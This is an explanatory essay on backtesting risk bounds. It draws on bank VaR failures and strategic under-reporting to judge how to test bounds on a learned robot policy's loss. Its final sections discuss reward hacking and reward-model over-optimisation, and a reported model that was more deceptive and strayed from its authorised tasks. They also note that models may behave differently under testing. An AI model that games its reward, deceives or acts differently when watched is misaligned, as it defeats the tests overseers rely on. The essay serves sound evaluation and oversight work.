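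In large samples, a correct model produces a test statistic above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. With 250 days and an expected exception rate of 1%, six exceptions give 3.56 and seven give 5.50, so a bank fails the test with seven or more. It also fails with no exceptions, which gives 5.03, because a VaR that is never exceeded is probably too high.

Regulators penalise banks for too many exceptions but not for too few. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996) divides the possible number of exceptions into three zones. In the American version of the rule, each zone has its own multiplier for converting VaR into required capital.

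| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | US capital multiplier | Chance if true coverage is 99% | Chance if it is 98% | Chance if it is 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3.00 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 3.40–3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

The probabilities come from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, the version now in force, which calls the middle zone amber. A model with 98% coverage has twice as many exceptions as it should but still falls in the green zone 44% of the time. If losses are normal, such a model understates the 99% VaR by about 12%.

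Moving the cut-off doesn't help much. If it were four exceptions instead of five, the 98% model would pass only 26% of the time, but an accurate model would fail 24% of the time. The Committee therefore rejected a single threshold. In the yellow zone, supervisors should ask the bank for more information before they act. To distinguish 98% coverage from 99% with a 5% chance of error either way, a supervisor would need about 1,650 independent trading days, which is more than six years. By then the bank will have changed its portfolio and probably its model.

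### Exceptions that come together

Kupiec's test and the Basel zones both assume that an exception today doesn't change the chance of one tomorrow. Peter Christoffersen published a test of that assumption in 1998. It estimates the chance of an exception separately for days that follow an exception and days that don't, and checks whether the two differ by more than luck would explain. Adding its statistic to Kupiec's gives a joint test of the exception rate and independence.

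Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, ran Kupiec's and Christoffersen's tests on six large American banks. One bank had three exceptions in 585 days, about half the expected number, so it passed Kupiec's test. But two of the three came on consecutive days, which is very unlikely if exceptions are independent and that rare, so the bank failed Christoffersen's test.

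Another bank also had three exceptions, all between August and October 1998. None came on consecutive days, so Christoffersen's test found nothing wrong. The standard version only checks for dependence from one day to the next, so it misses clusters of exceptions that are a week apart. Later tests use the lengths of the gaps between exceptions instead.

### Too high in calm years, too low in crises

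| Banks | Period | Exceptions | Expected at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six American | mostly January 1998 to March 2000 | 16 in 3,640 bank-days | 36 |
| The same six | August to October 1998 | 14 in 385 bank-days | 4 |
| Six Canadian | 1999 to 2005 | 2 in 7,354 bank-days | 74 |
| Nine American | January to March 2020 | 57 in about 560 bank-days | 6 |

The banks that Berkowitz and O'Brien studied had 16 exceptions, 14 of them in the three months around Russia's default. The other two occurred over more than 3,200 bank-days outside those months. The Canadian figures come from *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008), which concludes that the banks were systematically too cautious.

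Part of this caution came from how banks calculated and tested VaR. Several of the most cautious American banks calculated VaR separately for groups of positions and added up the results, which ignores diversification between the groups. Banks also compared VaR, which covers only changes in the value of their positions, with profits that included fees. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) show that this practice was common and can let a wrong model pass, because steady fee income offsets some trading losses.

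The banks' models were also slow to respond to changes in volatility. Berkowitz and O'Brien compared them with a GARCH model, a simple statistical model that raises its forecast of volatility after large moves. They fitted it to each bank's total profit and loss, without information about the bank's holdings. In the crisis months of 1998, the GARCH model's VaR rose by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks that had exceptions. The banks' own VaR figures ranged from 20% lower to 30% higher than in the preceding three months.

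The same thing happened on a larger scale ten years later. O’Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied five large American banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Before June 2007 most of the banks had almost no exceptions. After that, three of them had exceptions on 2.7% to 4% of days, and the other two on 5% and 10%. Over the whole period, the exception rate at four of the five banks was not significantly different from 1%, because excessive caution in the calm years offset the failures of the crisis. Tests for clustering still rejected the VaR measures of all five banks.

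Similarly, a bound on policy loss could have the right overall coverage but fail often on unfamiliar tasks. Suppose a designer tests a 95% bound on 100 tasks, and it holds on all 90 that resemble the demonstrations but fails on five of the ten that don't. Its overall coverage is 95%, but its coverage on the unfamiliar tasks is 50%.

Exceptions rose again in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that nine systemically important American banks averaged 6.3 exceptions each in a single quarter. It attributes this mainly to market conditions, since even the best GARCH models it tested had six exceptions on a simple mixture of shares and bonds. American regulators agreed and disregarded all exceptions between 6 and 27 March. Counting them would have added $3.3 billion to capital requirements when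 markets were already under strain.

That comparison is a fair defence of the people who built the models, since nobody had a much better model, but a weaker defence of the bounds, which failed about ten times as often as stated. The failures were also partly predictable. *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023) reports that a trading desk's exceptions over the previous ten business days helped predict its next ones, especially during the crisis.

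More recent shocks have caused fewer exceptions. American banks had 34 in the second quarter of 2025, when President Trump's tariff announcement shook markets, according to *US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic*. The same wider group of banks had 207 in the first quarter of 2020. In Europe, two exceptions in April 2025 helped bring Deutsche Bank's count to four, the most allowed in the green zone, according to *BNPP, Deutsche among EU banks hit by VAR breaches in April*. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty* puts the losses from American banks' exceptions at $631 million.

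*Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches* reports that three exceptions in the first quarter of 2026 pushed Goldman Sachs's multiplier above 3 for the first time in more than a decade. Buttle (2026), in *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers*, reports that American banks' exceptions then more than doubled in the third quarter, and that Bank of America and Goldman Sachs received higher multipliers.

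### Scoring a bound

Counting exceptions can't show which of two bounds is better. A bank that stated a VaR of a trillion dollars every day would never have an exception. Statisticians instead give each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. For a quantile, the usual penalty is the pinball loss. If the forecast is q and the actual loss is Z, the penalty is:

- α × (Z − q) if the loss exceeds the forecast;
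- (1 − α) × (q − Z) if it doesn't.

At the 90% level, the penalty is 0.90 for each $1 million by which the loss exceeds the forecast, and 0.10 for each $1 million by which the loss falls below it. For the trading desk in the first table of losses, the average penalty is 1.095 for a forecast of $1 million, 0.945 for $4 million, and 1.245 for $10 million. It is lowest at $4 million, which is the true 90% VaR. A forecaster who wants a low average penalty should therefore report the VaR they believe to be correct.

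A quantity is elicitable if some penalty of this kind has its lowest average at the true value. VaR is elicitable (apart from ties, where several forecasts do equally well), but Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2011 that expected shortfall is not. The hospital robots from earlier show why. One robot has a 4% chance of losing 100, so its 95% expected shortfall is 80. Suppose a second robot is certain to lose 80, so its expected shortfall is also 80. If a penalty worked for expected shortfall, 80 would be the best forecast for either robot. If a coin toss decides which robot the hospital uses, the average penalty for each forecast is halfway between its averages for the two robots, so the best forecast must still be 80. But the true expected shortfall is now 88, because the worst 5% of cases consist of two percentage points with a loss of 100 and three with a loss of 80.

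Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel showed in 2016 that a penalty can work if the forecaster reports VaR and expected shortfall together. The intuition comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. Once the VaR is known, expected shortfall is the average of the VaR plus the scaled excess loss above it, and averages are easy to score.

Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely argued in 2014 that elicitability matters for ranking forecasts but isn't needed to test a single one. One of their tests adds up the losses on exception days and compares the total with what the forecasts imply. Suppose a bank states a 97.5% expected shortfall of $10 million every day for 250 days. It should have 6.25 exceptions averaging $10 million, or $62.5 million in total. If the total is $100 million, the exceptions were too frequent or too large. Although the Basel Committee now bases capital on expected shortfall, its bank-wide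 backtest still uses the simpler method of counting exceptions to a one-day 99% VaR.

The pinball loss is useful for learned policies whenever the true loss is known. In Brown and Niekum's grid worlds, no policy can lose more than 10, so a bound of 10 has perfect coverage. If the true loss is 0.2, the pinball loss of that bound at the 95% level is 0.49, compared with 0.037 for a bound of 0.94.

### Planting the answer

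Researchers usually choose the reward function themselves so that they can calculate the true policy loss. They generate demonstrations from that function in a simulated task, compute the bound without using the function, and then check whether the true loss is within the bound.

There is a catch if they draw the planted function from the same prior that the method uses and generate the demonstrations with the same model of the demonstrator. Write D for the demonstrations. By the definition of VaR, the posterior probability that the loss is within the bound is at least α, whatever D turns out to be. Averaging over all the demonstrations that could have arisen gives:

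P(loss ≤ bound) = average over D of P(loss ≤ bound, given D) ≥ α

Bayes' rule therefore guarantees the right coverage on average, however unrealistic the prior and the demonstrator model are. If the bound fails too often, the code or the sampling must contain an error, or there must be too few samples. Statisticians use this kind of test to check their software, but passing it is no evidence that the assumptions hold for real people.

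In the nurse example, the bound of 2.775 on the quick lift comes from a uniform prior over w, the penalty per jolt. If researchers simulate nurses with values of w drawn from that prior and keep the cases where the nurse lifts carefully, w exceeds 0.975 in 5% of them, and the bound fails only in those. If 30% of real nurses who lift carefully had a w above 0.975, the bound would fail for 30% of that group, but no number of simulations with the uniform prior would reveal it.

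Brown and Niekum's main test was of this kind, so its 98% coverage mostly confirms that the computation works. The test also covered only 200 worlds, and the bound failed in four of them, which is compatible with a true failure rate from about 0.5% to 5%.

A planted test can check an assumption only if researchers deliberately break it, as Brown and Niekum did by simulating a demonstrator who slipped at random. Researchers could also plant a reward that depends on a feature missing from the robot's list, or simulate a demonstrator who makes a habitual mistake. These tests would still cover only the mistakes that researchers thought to include.

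### When has a robot seen enough?

The most thorough test of these bounds so far is by Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their robot uses the bound to decide when to stop asking for demonstrations. A threshold in raw reward units would mean little to a user, so they divide the policy loss by the gap between the best policy and one that acts at random:

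normalised loss = (return of best policy − return of robot's policy) / (return of best policy − return of random policy)

A value of 0 means the robot's policy is as good as the best policy, and 1 means it is no better than acting at random. The robot stops when its 95% VaR bound on this value falls below a threshold the user chooses. The threshold needs care because, if acting at random would be disastrous, even 10% of the gap between the best policy and a random one can be a serious loss.

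They tested the rule in two tasks with a finite list of situations (a grid and a simulated road) and two with continuous ones (landing a spacecraft and guiding a robot past lava). They compared it with two simpler rules. Under the first, the robot stops when its policy hasn't changed for several demonstrations in a row. Under the second, it sets some demonstrations aside and stops when its policy matches all of them.

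They scored each rule by its F1 score, which combines correct decisions to stop (TP), decisions to stop too early (FP) and failures to stop when the policy was already good enough (FN):

F1 = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN))

In the grid and driving tasks, the VaR rule scored close to the maximum of 1 at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.5, and it needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the rule that set some demonstrations aside. The rule that waited for a stable policy needed slightly fewer demonstrations than the VaR rule in those two tasks, but it scored much lower. A policy can be stable just because successive demonstrations repeat the same information.

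The F1 score treats stopping too early and missing a chance to stop as equally bad, which is wrong for safety. A robot that stops correctly 90 times, stops too early ten times and never misses a chance to stop still scores 0.95. The false-positive rate is therefore more informative. When Trinh and colleagues made some of the demonstrations suboptimal, this rate stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. Overall accuracy stayed above 95% until the share passed roughly 30%.

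The researchers also tried bounding the robot's improvement over an existing policy instead of its shortfall from the best one. This bound scored at least 0.95 in both types of task, even when the robot had to be confident of a 60% improvement. When the robot could choose where to get its next demonstration, it needed to see about 13% fewer situations.

Finally, they recruited 11 people from a university campus to teach the robot in the grid and driving tasks. Participants didn't know which stopping rule was in use. Afterwards, they rated how well the robot's policy matched what they had intended, on a scale from 1 to 5.

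| | VaR bound | Stable policy | Demonstrations set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: share of situations demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Grid: average rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: share of situations demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving: average rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The VaR rule needed significantly fewer demonstrations, but the differences in ratings were not statistically significant. The demonstrations came from real people who each had an explicit reward function, supplied by the researchers or written by the participant, and this is the most useful part of the design. On average, 14% of their demonstrations were suboptimal in the grid and 8% in the driving task, where they had chosen the reward themselves.

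A study like this could test the model of the demonstrator on actual human errors by comparing each bound with the participant's true loss. Trinh and colleagues report ratings instead, and 11 participants would be too few anyway. If the bound had held for all 11, that would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above 24%. The design also can't show whether the robot's reward function lacks a feature, because the participants' reward functions used the same features.

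### When the reward is observed

In many other tasks, the agent sees its reward. An online shop, for example, records whether a customer buys. Brown and Niekum drew on earlier work on such cases, including *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* by Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh (2015). Its method uses records of an old policy to put a lower bound on a new policy's return before anyone deploys it.

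The method weights each recorded episode by the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's return. The method doesn't require a prior over reward functions, and with a suitable inequality the bound holds for any distribution of returns.

The weights can become very large. Suppose that in each of ten steps the new policy takes a certain action 90% of the time and the old one took it 50% of the time. An episode with that action at every step has a weight of 1.8¹⁰, or 357. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a standard Hoeffding bound would need about 19 million episodes to get within 0.1 of the estimate. Thomas and colleagues cap the largest weights. Capping can only lower the average, so the result is still a valid lower bound, and it needs far less data. In 2017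 Josiah Hanna, Peter Stone and Scott Niekum proposed resampling the records many times, fitting a model of the environment to each sample and taking a quantile of the predicted returns. This method needs even less data, but its bound is only approximate and depends on the model.

Anyone can check a bound on a policy's average return by deploying the policy and averaging its returns. Policy loss is harder to check, even when the reward is visible, because it also depends on the return of the best policy, and that policy may be unknown. Comparing the policy with an existing one avoids this problem. For a hospital, the existing policy could be the way its nurses lift now.

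### How many trials?

Some failures, such as a robot dropping a patient, are obvious without a reward function. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence once that chance is at most 5%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
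|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A robot's failure rate has to be well below the limit for the robot to have a good chance of passing. At 0.5%, half the rate the testers want to rule out, it would get through 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time.

The trials must also be independent, but a robot that has misunderstood its nurse repeats the mistake with every similar patient. So 299 lifts test its motors and grip 299 times, but test the bound on its policy loss only once. To show that a 95% bound fails at most 5% of the time, testers would need at least 59 robots that had each learned from a different person, and the bound would have to hold for all of them.

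### What a real backtest would need

The Basel Committee asks banks to compare VaR with the profit or loss they would have made if they had kept the previous day's portfolio unchanged. Their actual profit or loss can be very different because it includes trading during the day. Abboud and colleagues found that in March 2020, banks' revenue from this trading more than made up for the losses on their opening positions. Similarly, a robot's policy should be judged without human help. If a nurse steps in whenever a lift looks rough, the patients' records will make the policy look better than it is. Testers should also fix the policy and the bound before they collect any outcomes, as a bank does each evening.

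The next step is to measure the loss with information that the bound didn't use. In the nurse example, a tester could ask how many extra minutes the nurse would accept to avoid one jolt. An answer of three minutes implies that w is 0.75, so the quick lift has a loss of 0.75, well within the bound of 2.775. Any answer above 39 minutes would be an exception. People's answers to such questions are unreliable, so the tester should ask in several ways and also let the nurse watch some lifts. Of these methods, only an open question about what was wrong with a lift could reveal a missing feature.

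The tester can find an exception without knowing the best policy, because policy loss is at least as large as the robot's shortfall from any other policy. If the nurse judges an alternative to be better than the robot's policy by more than the bound, the bound has failed. This method will miss some exceptions, because a still better policy may exist that nobody has tried.

Testers should report results separately for familiar and unfamiliar tasks, because the bank data suggest that a single overall rate can hide the failures that matter most. This requires more testing, since showing that a 95% bound holds on unfamiliar tasks takes at least 59 demonstrators who each set such a task, no matter how many familiar tasks the robots have already passed. A hospital with ten nurses could discover that its bound was wrong, but ten successes would rule out only failure rates above 26%.

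## What happens when the bound decides something?

A bank's VaR limits what its traders may hold and helps set its capital, and a hospital could decide whether to use a robot based on a bound on policy loss. Such uses give people a reason to lower the figure, and they can often do so without reducing the risk. They can change their positions so that the losses lie beyond the quantile, change the model that produces the figure, or calculate many figures and act on the lowest.

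### Pushing losses beyond the quantile

The trading desk in the first table of losses has a 95% VaR of $4 million and a 95% expected shortfall of $18 million. Suppose a trader there collects a premium of $3 million a day for insurance that pays out $200 million on the 1% of days when the desk already loses $50 million. The average payout is $2 million a day, so the trade looks profitable. Every loss falls by the premium except the largest, which rises to $247 million. The 95% VaR drops to $1 million and the 99% VaR from $10 million to $7 million, but the 95% expected shortfall rises to $55 million. If the desk has a limit on VaR, it now has room to sell more of this insurance.

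An investor can end up in a similar position without trying to evade anything. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out the best response to a VaR limit for an investor who can insure against any outcome. The investor must finish the year above some floor with a probability of, say, 99%. Insurance against the worst outcomes costs the most, so the investor insures against moderately bad outcomes and leaves exactly the worst 1% uncovered. Paying for this insurance leaves the investor with less money in those worst outcomes than an investor with no limit would have.

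The table applies their formulas to the parameters from their illustrations. Each investor starts with $1.00, and the floor is $0.90. The last row shows their alternative to VaR, a one-cent cap on the average shortfall below the floor, measured in present value.

| Limit | Chance of ending below $0.90 | Wealth in the median outcome | Wealth at the edge of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | $1.14 | $0.45 |
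| VaR | 1% | $1.02 | $0.40 |
| Average shortfall | 3% | $1.01 | $0.74 |

The VaR limit greatly reduces how often the investor ends below the floor. But throughout the worst 1% of outcomes, the investor has about 11% less than with no limit. With a cap on the average shortfall instead, the investor ends below the floor more often than with the VaR limit but keeps far more in the worst outcomes.

Basak and Shapiro also found that, partway through a bad year, an investor with a VaR limit may hold more shares than one without, in the hope of getting back above the floor. These results depend on their model of the market, so a VaR limit can make the worst losses larger but doesn't always do so. When Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added sudden price jumps, the investor moved towards insuring against every outcome, which eased the problem.

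### When a program minimises VaR

A program that searches for the policy with the lowest VaR can make the same trade. Suppose it has sampled 100 reward functions from the posterior. Policy A has a loss of 2 under all of them. Policy B has a loss of 1 under 95 of them and 1,000 under the other five. The 95% VaR is 2 for A and 1 for B, so the program picks B. The 95% expected shortfall is 2 for A and 1,000 for B.

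The margin that Brown and Niekum add for sampling error happens to prevent this mistake. With 100 samples, their formula uses the second-largest loss, which for B is 1,000. But if B lost 1,000 under only one of the 100 reward functions, the formula would give a bound of 1 and the program would pick B again.

Brown and Niekum tried minimising VaR on a small grid of white and red cells with a single demonstration, much as in the later BROIL test. Their program started with the policy that was best under the most likely reward function. It then repeatedly changed the action in whichever cell lowered the 99% VaR most, until no single change helped. The final policy avoided red cells, which the original had treated as only slightly worse than white, so minimising VaR made the robot more cautious in this test.

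A different posterior could have reversed the result. Suppose a detour around the red cells has a loss of 0.2 if red is harmless and 0 if it is dangerous, while a shortcut across them has a loss of 0 if red is harmless and 5 if it is dangerous.

| Probability that red is dangerous | 99% VaR of the detour | 99% VaR of the shortcut | 99% expected shortfall of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.2 | 5 | 5 |
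| 0.5% | 0.2 | 0 | 2.5 |

The program takes the detour at 3% and the shortcut at 0.5%, and at 0.5% it would take the shortcut even if the possible loss were 500. The detour's expected shortfall is 0.2 in both rows, so a program that minimised expected shortfall would take the detour either way. With only one demonstration, Brown and Niekum's posterior presumably left more than 1% of its probability on reward functions that made red very bad. More demonstrations could reduce that probability to below 1% without ruling out the danger.

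### JPMorgan's new model

In 2012 JPMorgan's chief investment office lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, in positions so large that the press called the trader behind them the "London Whale". The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in 2013 that the office had exceeded its VaR limit in January 2012 and had pushed the whole bank over its own limit. The bank temporarily raised the bank-wide limit. At the end of the month it adopted a new VaR model for the office, and the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. That ended the breach, and the traders kept adding to their positions.

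The new model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and someone had to copy and paste data from one to the next by hand, according to the bank's own report, quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new values instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct result is 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8%. The error halved the measured volatility wherever it occurred. The bank could not determine how much it had lowered the VaR.

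SR 11-7 was already in force, and the bank reviewed the model. But the modeller reported to a trader, who urged the modeller by e-mail to keep up the pressure on the reviewers. The trader may have believed that the new model was better. Even so, people who wanted a lower figure could influence the model that produced it.

On 13 April the bank reported that the office's VaR had averaged $67 million in the first quarter. In May it disclosed a loss of $2 billion and revised the average to $129 million, according to InvestmentNews' *Hardy har VAR*. The final loss was about 48 times the revised figure, but it built up over months, whereas this VaR covered a single day. The old model wouldn't necessarily have predicted such a loss, but it had produced a breach that somebody had to explain, and the new model removed that breach.

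The recorded losses were also unreliable. According to Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going*, the Senate report found that managers had pressured traders to understate losses by some $660 million over several months. A test that counts exceptions can't catch a faulty model if the bank understates its losses. The bank had sent its supervisor, the OCC, reports showing hundreds of limit breaches, but officials said they had been focusing on parts of the bank they considered riskier. One official agreed at the Senate hearing that the new risk measurements should have been a red flag.

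### Banks that are short of capital

Evidence from many banks suggests that JPMorgan's case was part of a wider problem. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses quarterly VaR figures and exceptions from large American, European and Canadian banks for 2002 to 2013. A correct 99% VaR should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter, whatever risks the bank takes, because a riskier bank should report a higher VaR. The average was 0.54, but when a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter.

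The comparison accounts for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them in the same quarter, but a bank's model might still happen to get worse just when its capital runs low. Begley and colleagues therefore looked at the boundary between Basel's green and yellow zones. A bank with four exceptions in the past year has a stronger reason to avoid another than a bank with five, because the fifth brings a higher multiplier and closer supervision. Banks just over the boundary had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just under it.

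Exceptions also come in clusters, so a bank that has just had its fifth may simply be going through a bad period. That explanation is less convincing for the link with capital, which remained when the researchers controlled for earlier exceptions. The link was also stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, so reported VaR was least reliable when supervisors most needed it.

The penalty for underreporting VaR gives a bank little reason to be honest. Suppose a bank's true 99% VaR is $20 million and it reports $16 million. With the usual multiplier of three, it needs $48 million of capital instead of $60 million. If its losses are normally distributed, it will have about eight exceptions in a year, which raises the multiplier to 3.75 and the requirement back to $60 million. The bank loses the saving but pays no fine, and the higher multiplier applies only after the exceptions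 have accumulated. By then, raising capital may be easier. The supervisor can take other measures, such as requiring a better model, but a bank that needs capital today may accept that risk.

Sizova also reports evidence of under-reporting, from a larger data set. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) compared banks that shared a loan to the same borrower, and found that banks with less capital gave lower estimates of its risk. Differences in what the banks held can't explain this, because the loan was the same. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova studied how banks under-report. They found that reported risk varies systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of past data, and that banks with low equity choose less conservative methods.

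Regulators have measured how much latitude these choices give banks. For the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)*, 15 international banks calculated the risk of the same hypothetical portfolios. A second exercise confirmed that the resulting capital requirements varied significantly and found more variation for complex positions, according to Investment Executive. Modelling choices were a major cause. The variation suggests that a bank could lower its figure considerably with a model that other banks would recognise as reasonable. It isn't evidence of under-reporting, because the banks did not have to hold capital against these portfolios.

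The designer of a learned policy has similar freedom. In the example with ten choices, raising the confidence parameter c from 4 to 5 lowered the bound from 0.1 to 0, and the demonstrations couldn't show which value was right. A designer who tries both may honestly conclude that 5 is more realistic, especially if the project depends on the lower bound. Reviewers can ask the designer to choose the features, the prior and the range of c before calculating any bound, and to record every later change. In banking, a leverage ratio avoids this problem because it doesn't use a risk model, though the bank can still change its positions.

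### Choosing the lowest of twenty bounds

Selection can make a bound too low even if every model is sound and everyone is honest. Suppose 20 suppliers each offer a hospital a robot. Each supplier estimates its robot's policy loss in a separate set of trials, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.2. To get a 95% upper bound, the supplier adds 1.645 × 0.2, or 0.33, to the estimate.

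Each bound holds 95% of the time. The chance that all 20 hold is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one fails. The hospital then buys the robot with the lowest bound. If every robot has a true loss of 1, the lowest bound fails whenever any bound fails.

| Level of each bound | Average bound | Average of the lowest of 20 | Chance that the lowest is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.33 | 0.96 | 64% |
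| 99.75% | 1.56 | 1.19 | 5% |

In the second row, the hospital corrects for this by dividing the permitted 5% error by the number of candidates, which leaves 0.25% for each. Alternatively, it can use the first trials to choose a robot and fresh ones to calculate a new 95% bound. The problem is smaller if one robot is much better than the rest, because the hospital will then usually choose it on merit.

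Dividing the error is less practical when a program chooses the policy. A 9-by-9 grid with four actions in each cell has 4⁸¹, or about 6 × 10⁴⁸, policies that take a fixed action in each cell. Dividing 5% by that number would place each bound about 15 standard deviations above its estimate, and a normal distribution isn't reliable that far into the tail.

Bounds from a single posterior need no such correction if the posterior is right. Given the demonstrations, any policy's loss is at or below its exact 95% VaR with a posterior probability of at least 95%. This remains true of the policy with the lowest VaR, no matter how many policies a designer compares. Policy B's bound of 1, for example, holds with 95% probability, however bad the other 5% may be.

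In practice, a program works from a sample of reward functions, and a search will favour policies that happen to look good on that sample. Expected shortfall is vulnerable to this too. The earlier policy with a rare loss of 10 has a true 95% expected shortfall of 1.18, but the estimate is 1.00 in 61% of samples of 495 reward functions. Suppose the program compares 20 such policies, each with its large loss under different reward functions, and a safer policy whose expected shortfall is 1.10. At least one of the 20 will almost certainly appear to have an expected shortfall of 1.00, so the program will choose it over the safer one.

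After choosing a policy, the program should therefore draw new reward functions and recalculate the bound. It needs a larger sample, since another 495 would probably miss the large loss again, while 10,000 would almost never miss it. This requires only more computing time. However, the new sample comes from the same posterior, so if the posterior is wrong, the new bound will be too.

### Over-optimised reward models

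When the posterior is wrong, a search for the lowest bound tends to find the policies whose losses the posterior underestimates most. AI researchers know this problem from training on a proxy, a reward function that stands in for what the designers want. Aldridge and Krawciw trace it to a 2016 paper in which Dario Amodei and colleagues described reward hacking, where an agent scores well on the proxy in a way its designers did not intend. In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues formally defined a proxy as hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. They showed that, without restrictive assumptions, most pairs of proxy and true reward are hackable.

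That result shows that harmful changes exist, but not that training will find them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens in practice. They treated one large reward model as the truth and trained smaller ones on its judgements. As they optimised a language model's answers against a smaller reward model, that model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

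In one of their methods, the program generates n answers and keeps the one that the smaller model scores highest. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the original ones. The true improvement then fits a simple curve:

true improvement = d × (g − h·d)

The constants g and h depend on the reward model. The improvement is greatest at d = g/(2h) and disappears by d = g/h. Choosing the best of 20 answers gives d ≈ 1.4, and the best of 1,000 gives d ≈ 2.4. Moderate selection can therefore help even when the proxy is imperfect, but the designers need some measure of the true reward to know when to stop.

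In *Best-of-Tails* (2026), the shape of the reward's tail depends on the prompt, so a safe amount of selection for one prompt may be too much for another. In November 2026, Aldridge and Krawciw recommended that financial firms review an AI agent's reward function as rigorously as any other risk policy.

Optimising against a learned reward can still produce a good policy, such as the 401-point Breakout policy. But Brown and colleagues needed the game's true score to know that this policy was good.

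A bound on policy loss is also a proxy. Training a policy for millions of steps to lower the bound can exploit the bound's errors, so designers should expect the final policy to be among those for which the bound is least accurate. The bound's coverage on ordinary policies is therefore little evidence of its coverage on that one. Calculating the bound once, for a policy that somebody else has produced, involves no such search.

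### Outside reviewers

Supervisors are supposed to prevent banks from choosing convenient figures. They can inspect a bank's models, compare its VaR with daily results, and require more capital. JPMorgan's case shows that even with these powers, a supervisor can overlook warnings it has already received.

Outside reviewers of AI developers have much weaker powers. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In a separate review that November, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. METR could reach these conclusions because Anthropic had given it access to internal data. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying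 that publishing it could accelerate other developers.

This is some evidence that outside review can correct a developer's own account, though not that Anthropic understated the figure deliberately. The pace of AI progress is also a different quantity from policy loss. A bank supervisor that found an understated VaR could raise the bank's capital requirement. METR could publish its disagreement, but readers could not check most of the evidence behind it.

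Developers sometimes act on unfavourable test results without an outside reviewer, even when that means a costly delay. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal said that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. This case can't show how often developers relax a standard or adjust a test instead, because outsiders seldom hear when they do.

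OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A developer may well fix a fault between models, but repeated testing also creates a selection problem. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, and the developer makes five attempts without fixing the fault, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. Training against the test would make a false pass even more likely. AI models may also behave differently in testing than in use.

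A reviewer can reduce these risks by using tests that the developer hasn't seen and by asking how many earlier versions failed. Banks can't choose which trading days count towards their exceptions, but a developer can choose which tests to run and which results to publish unless a reviewer has the authority to take that choice away.
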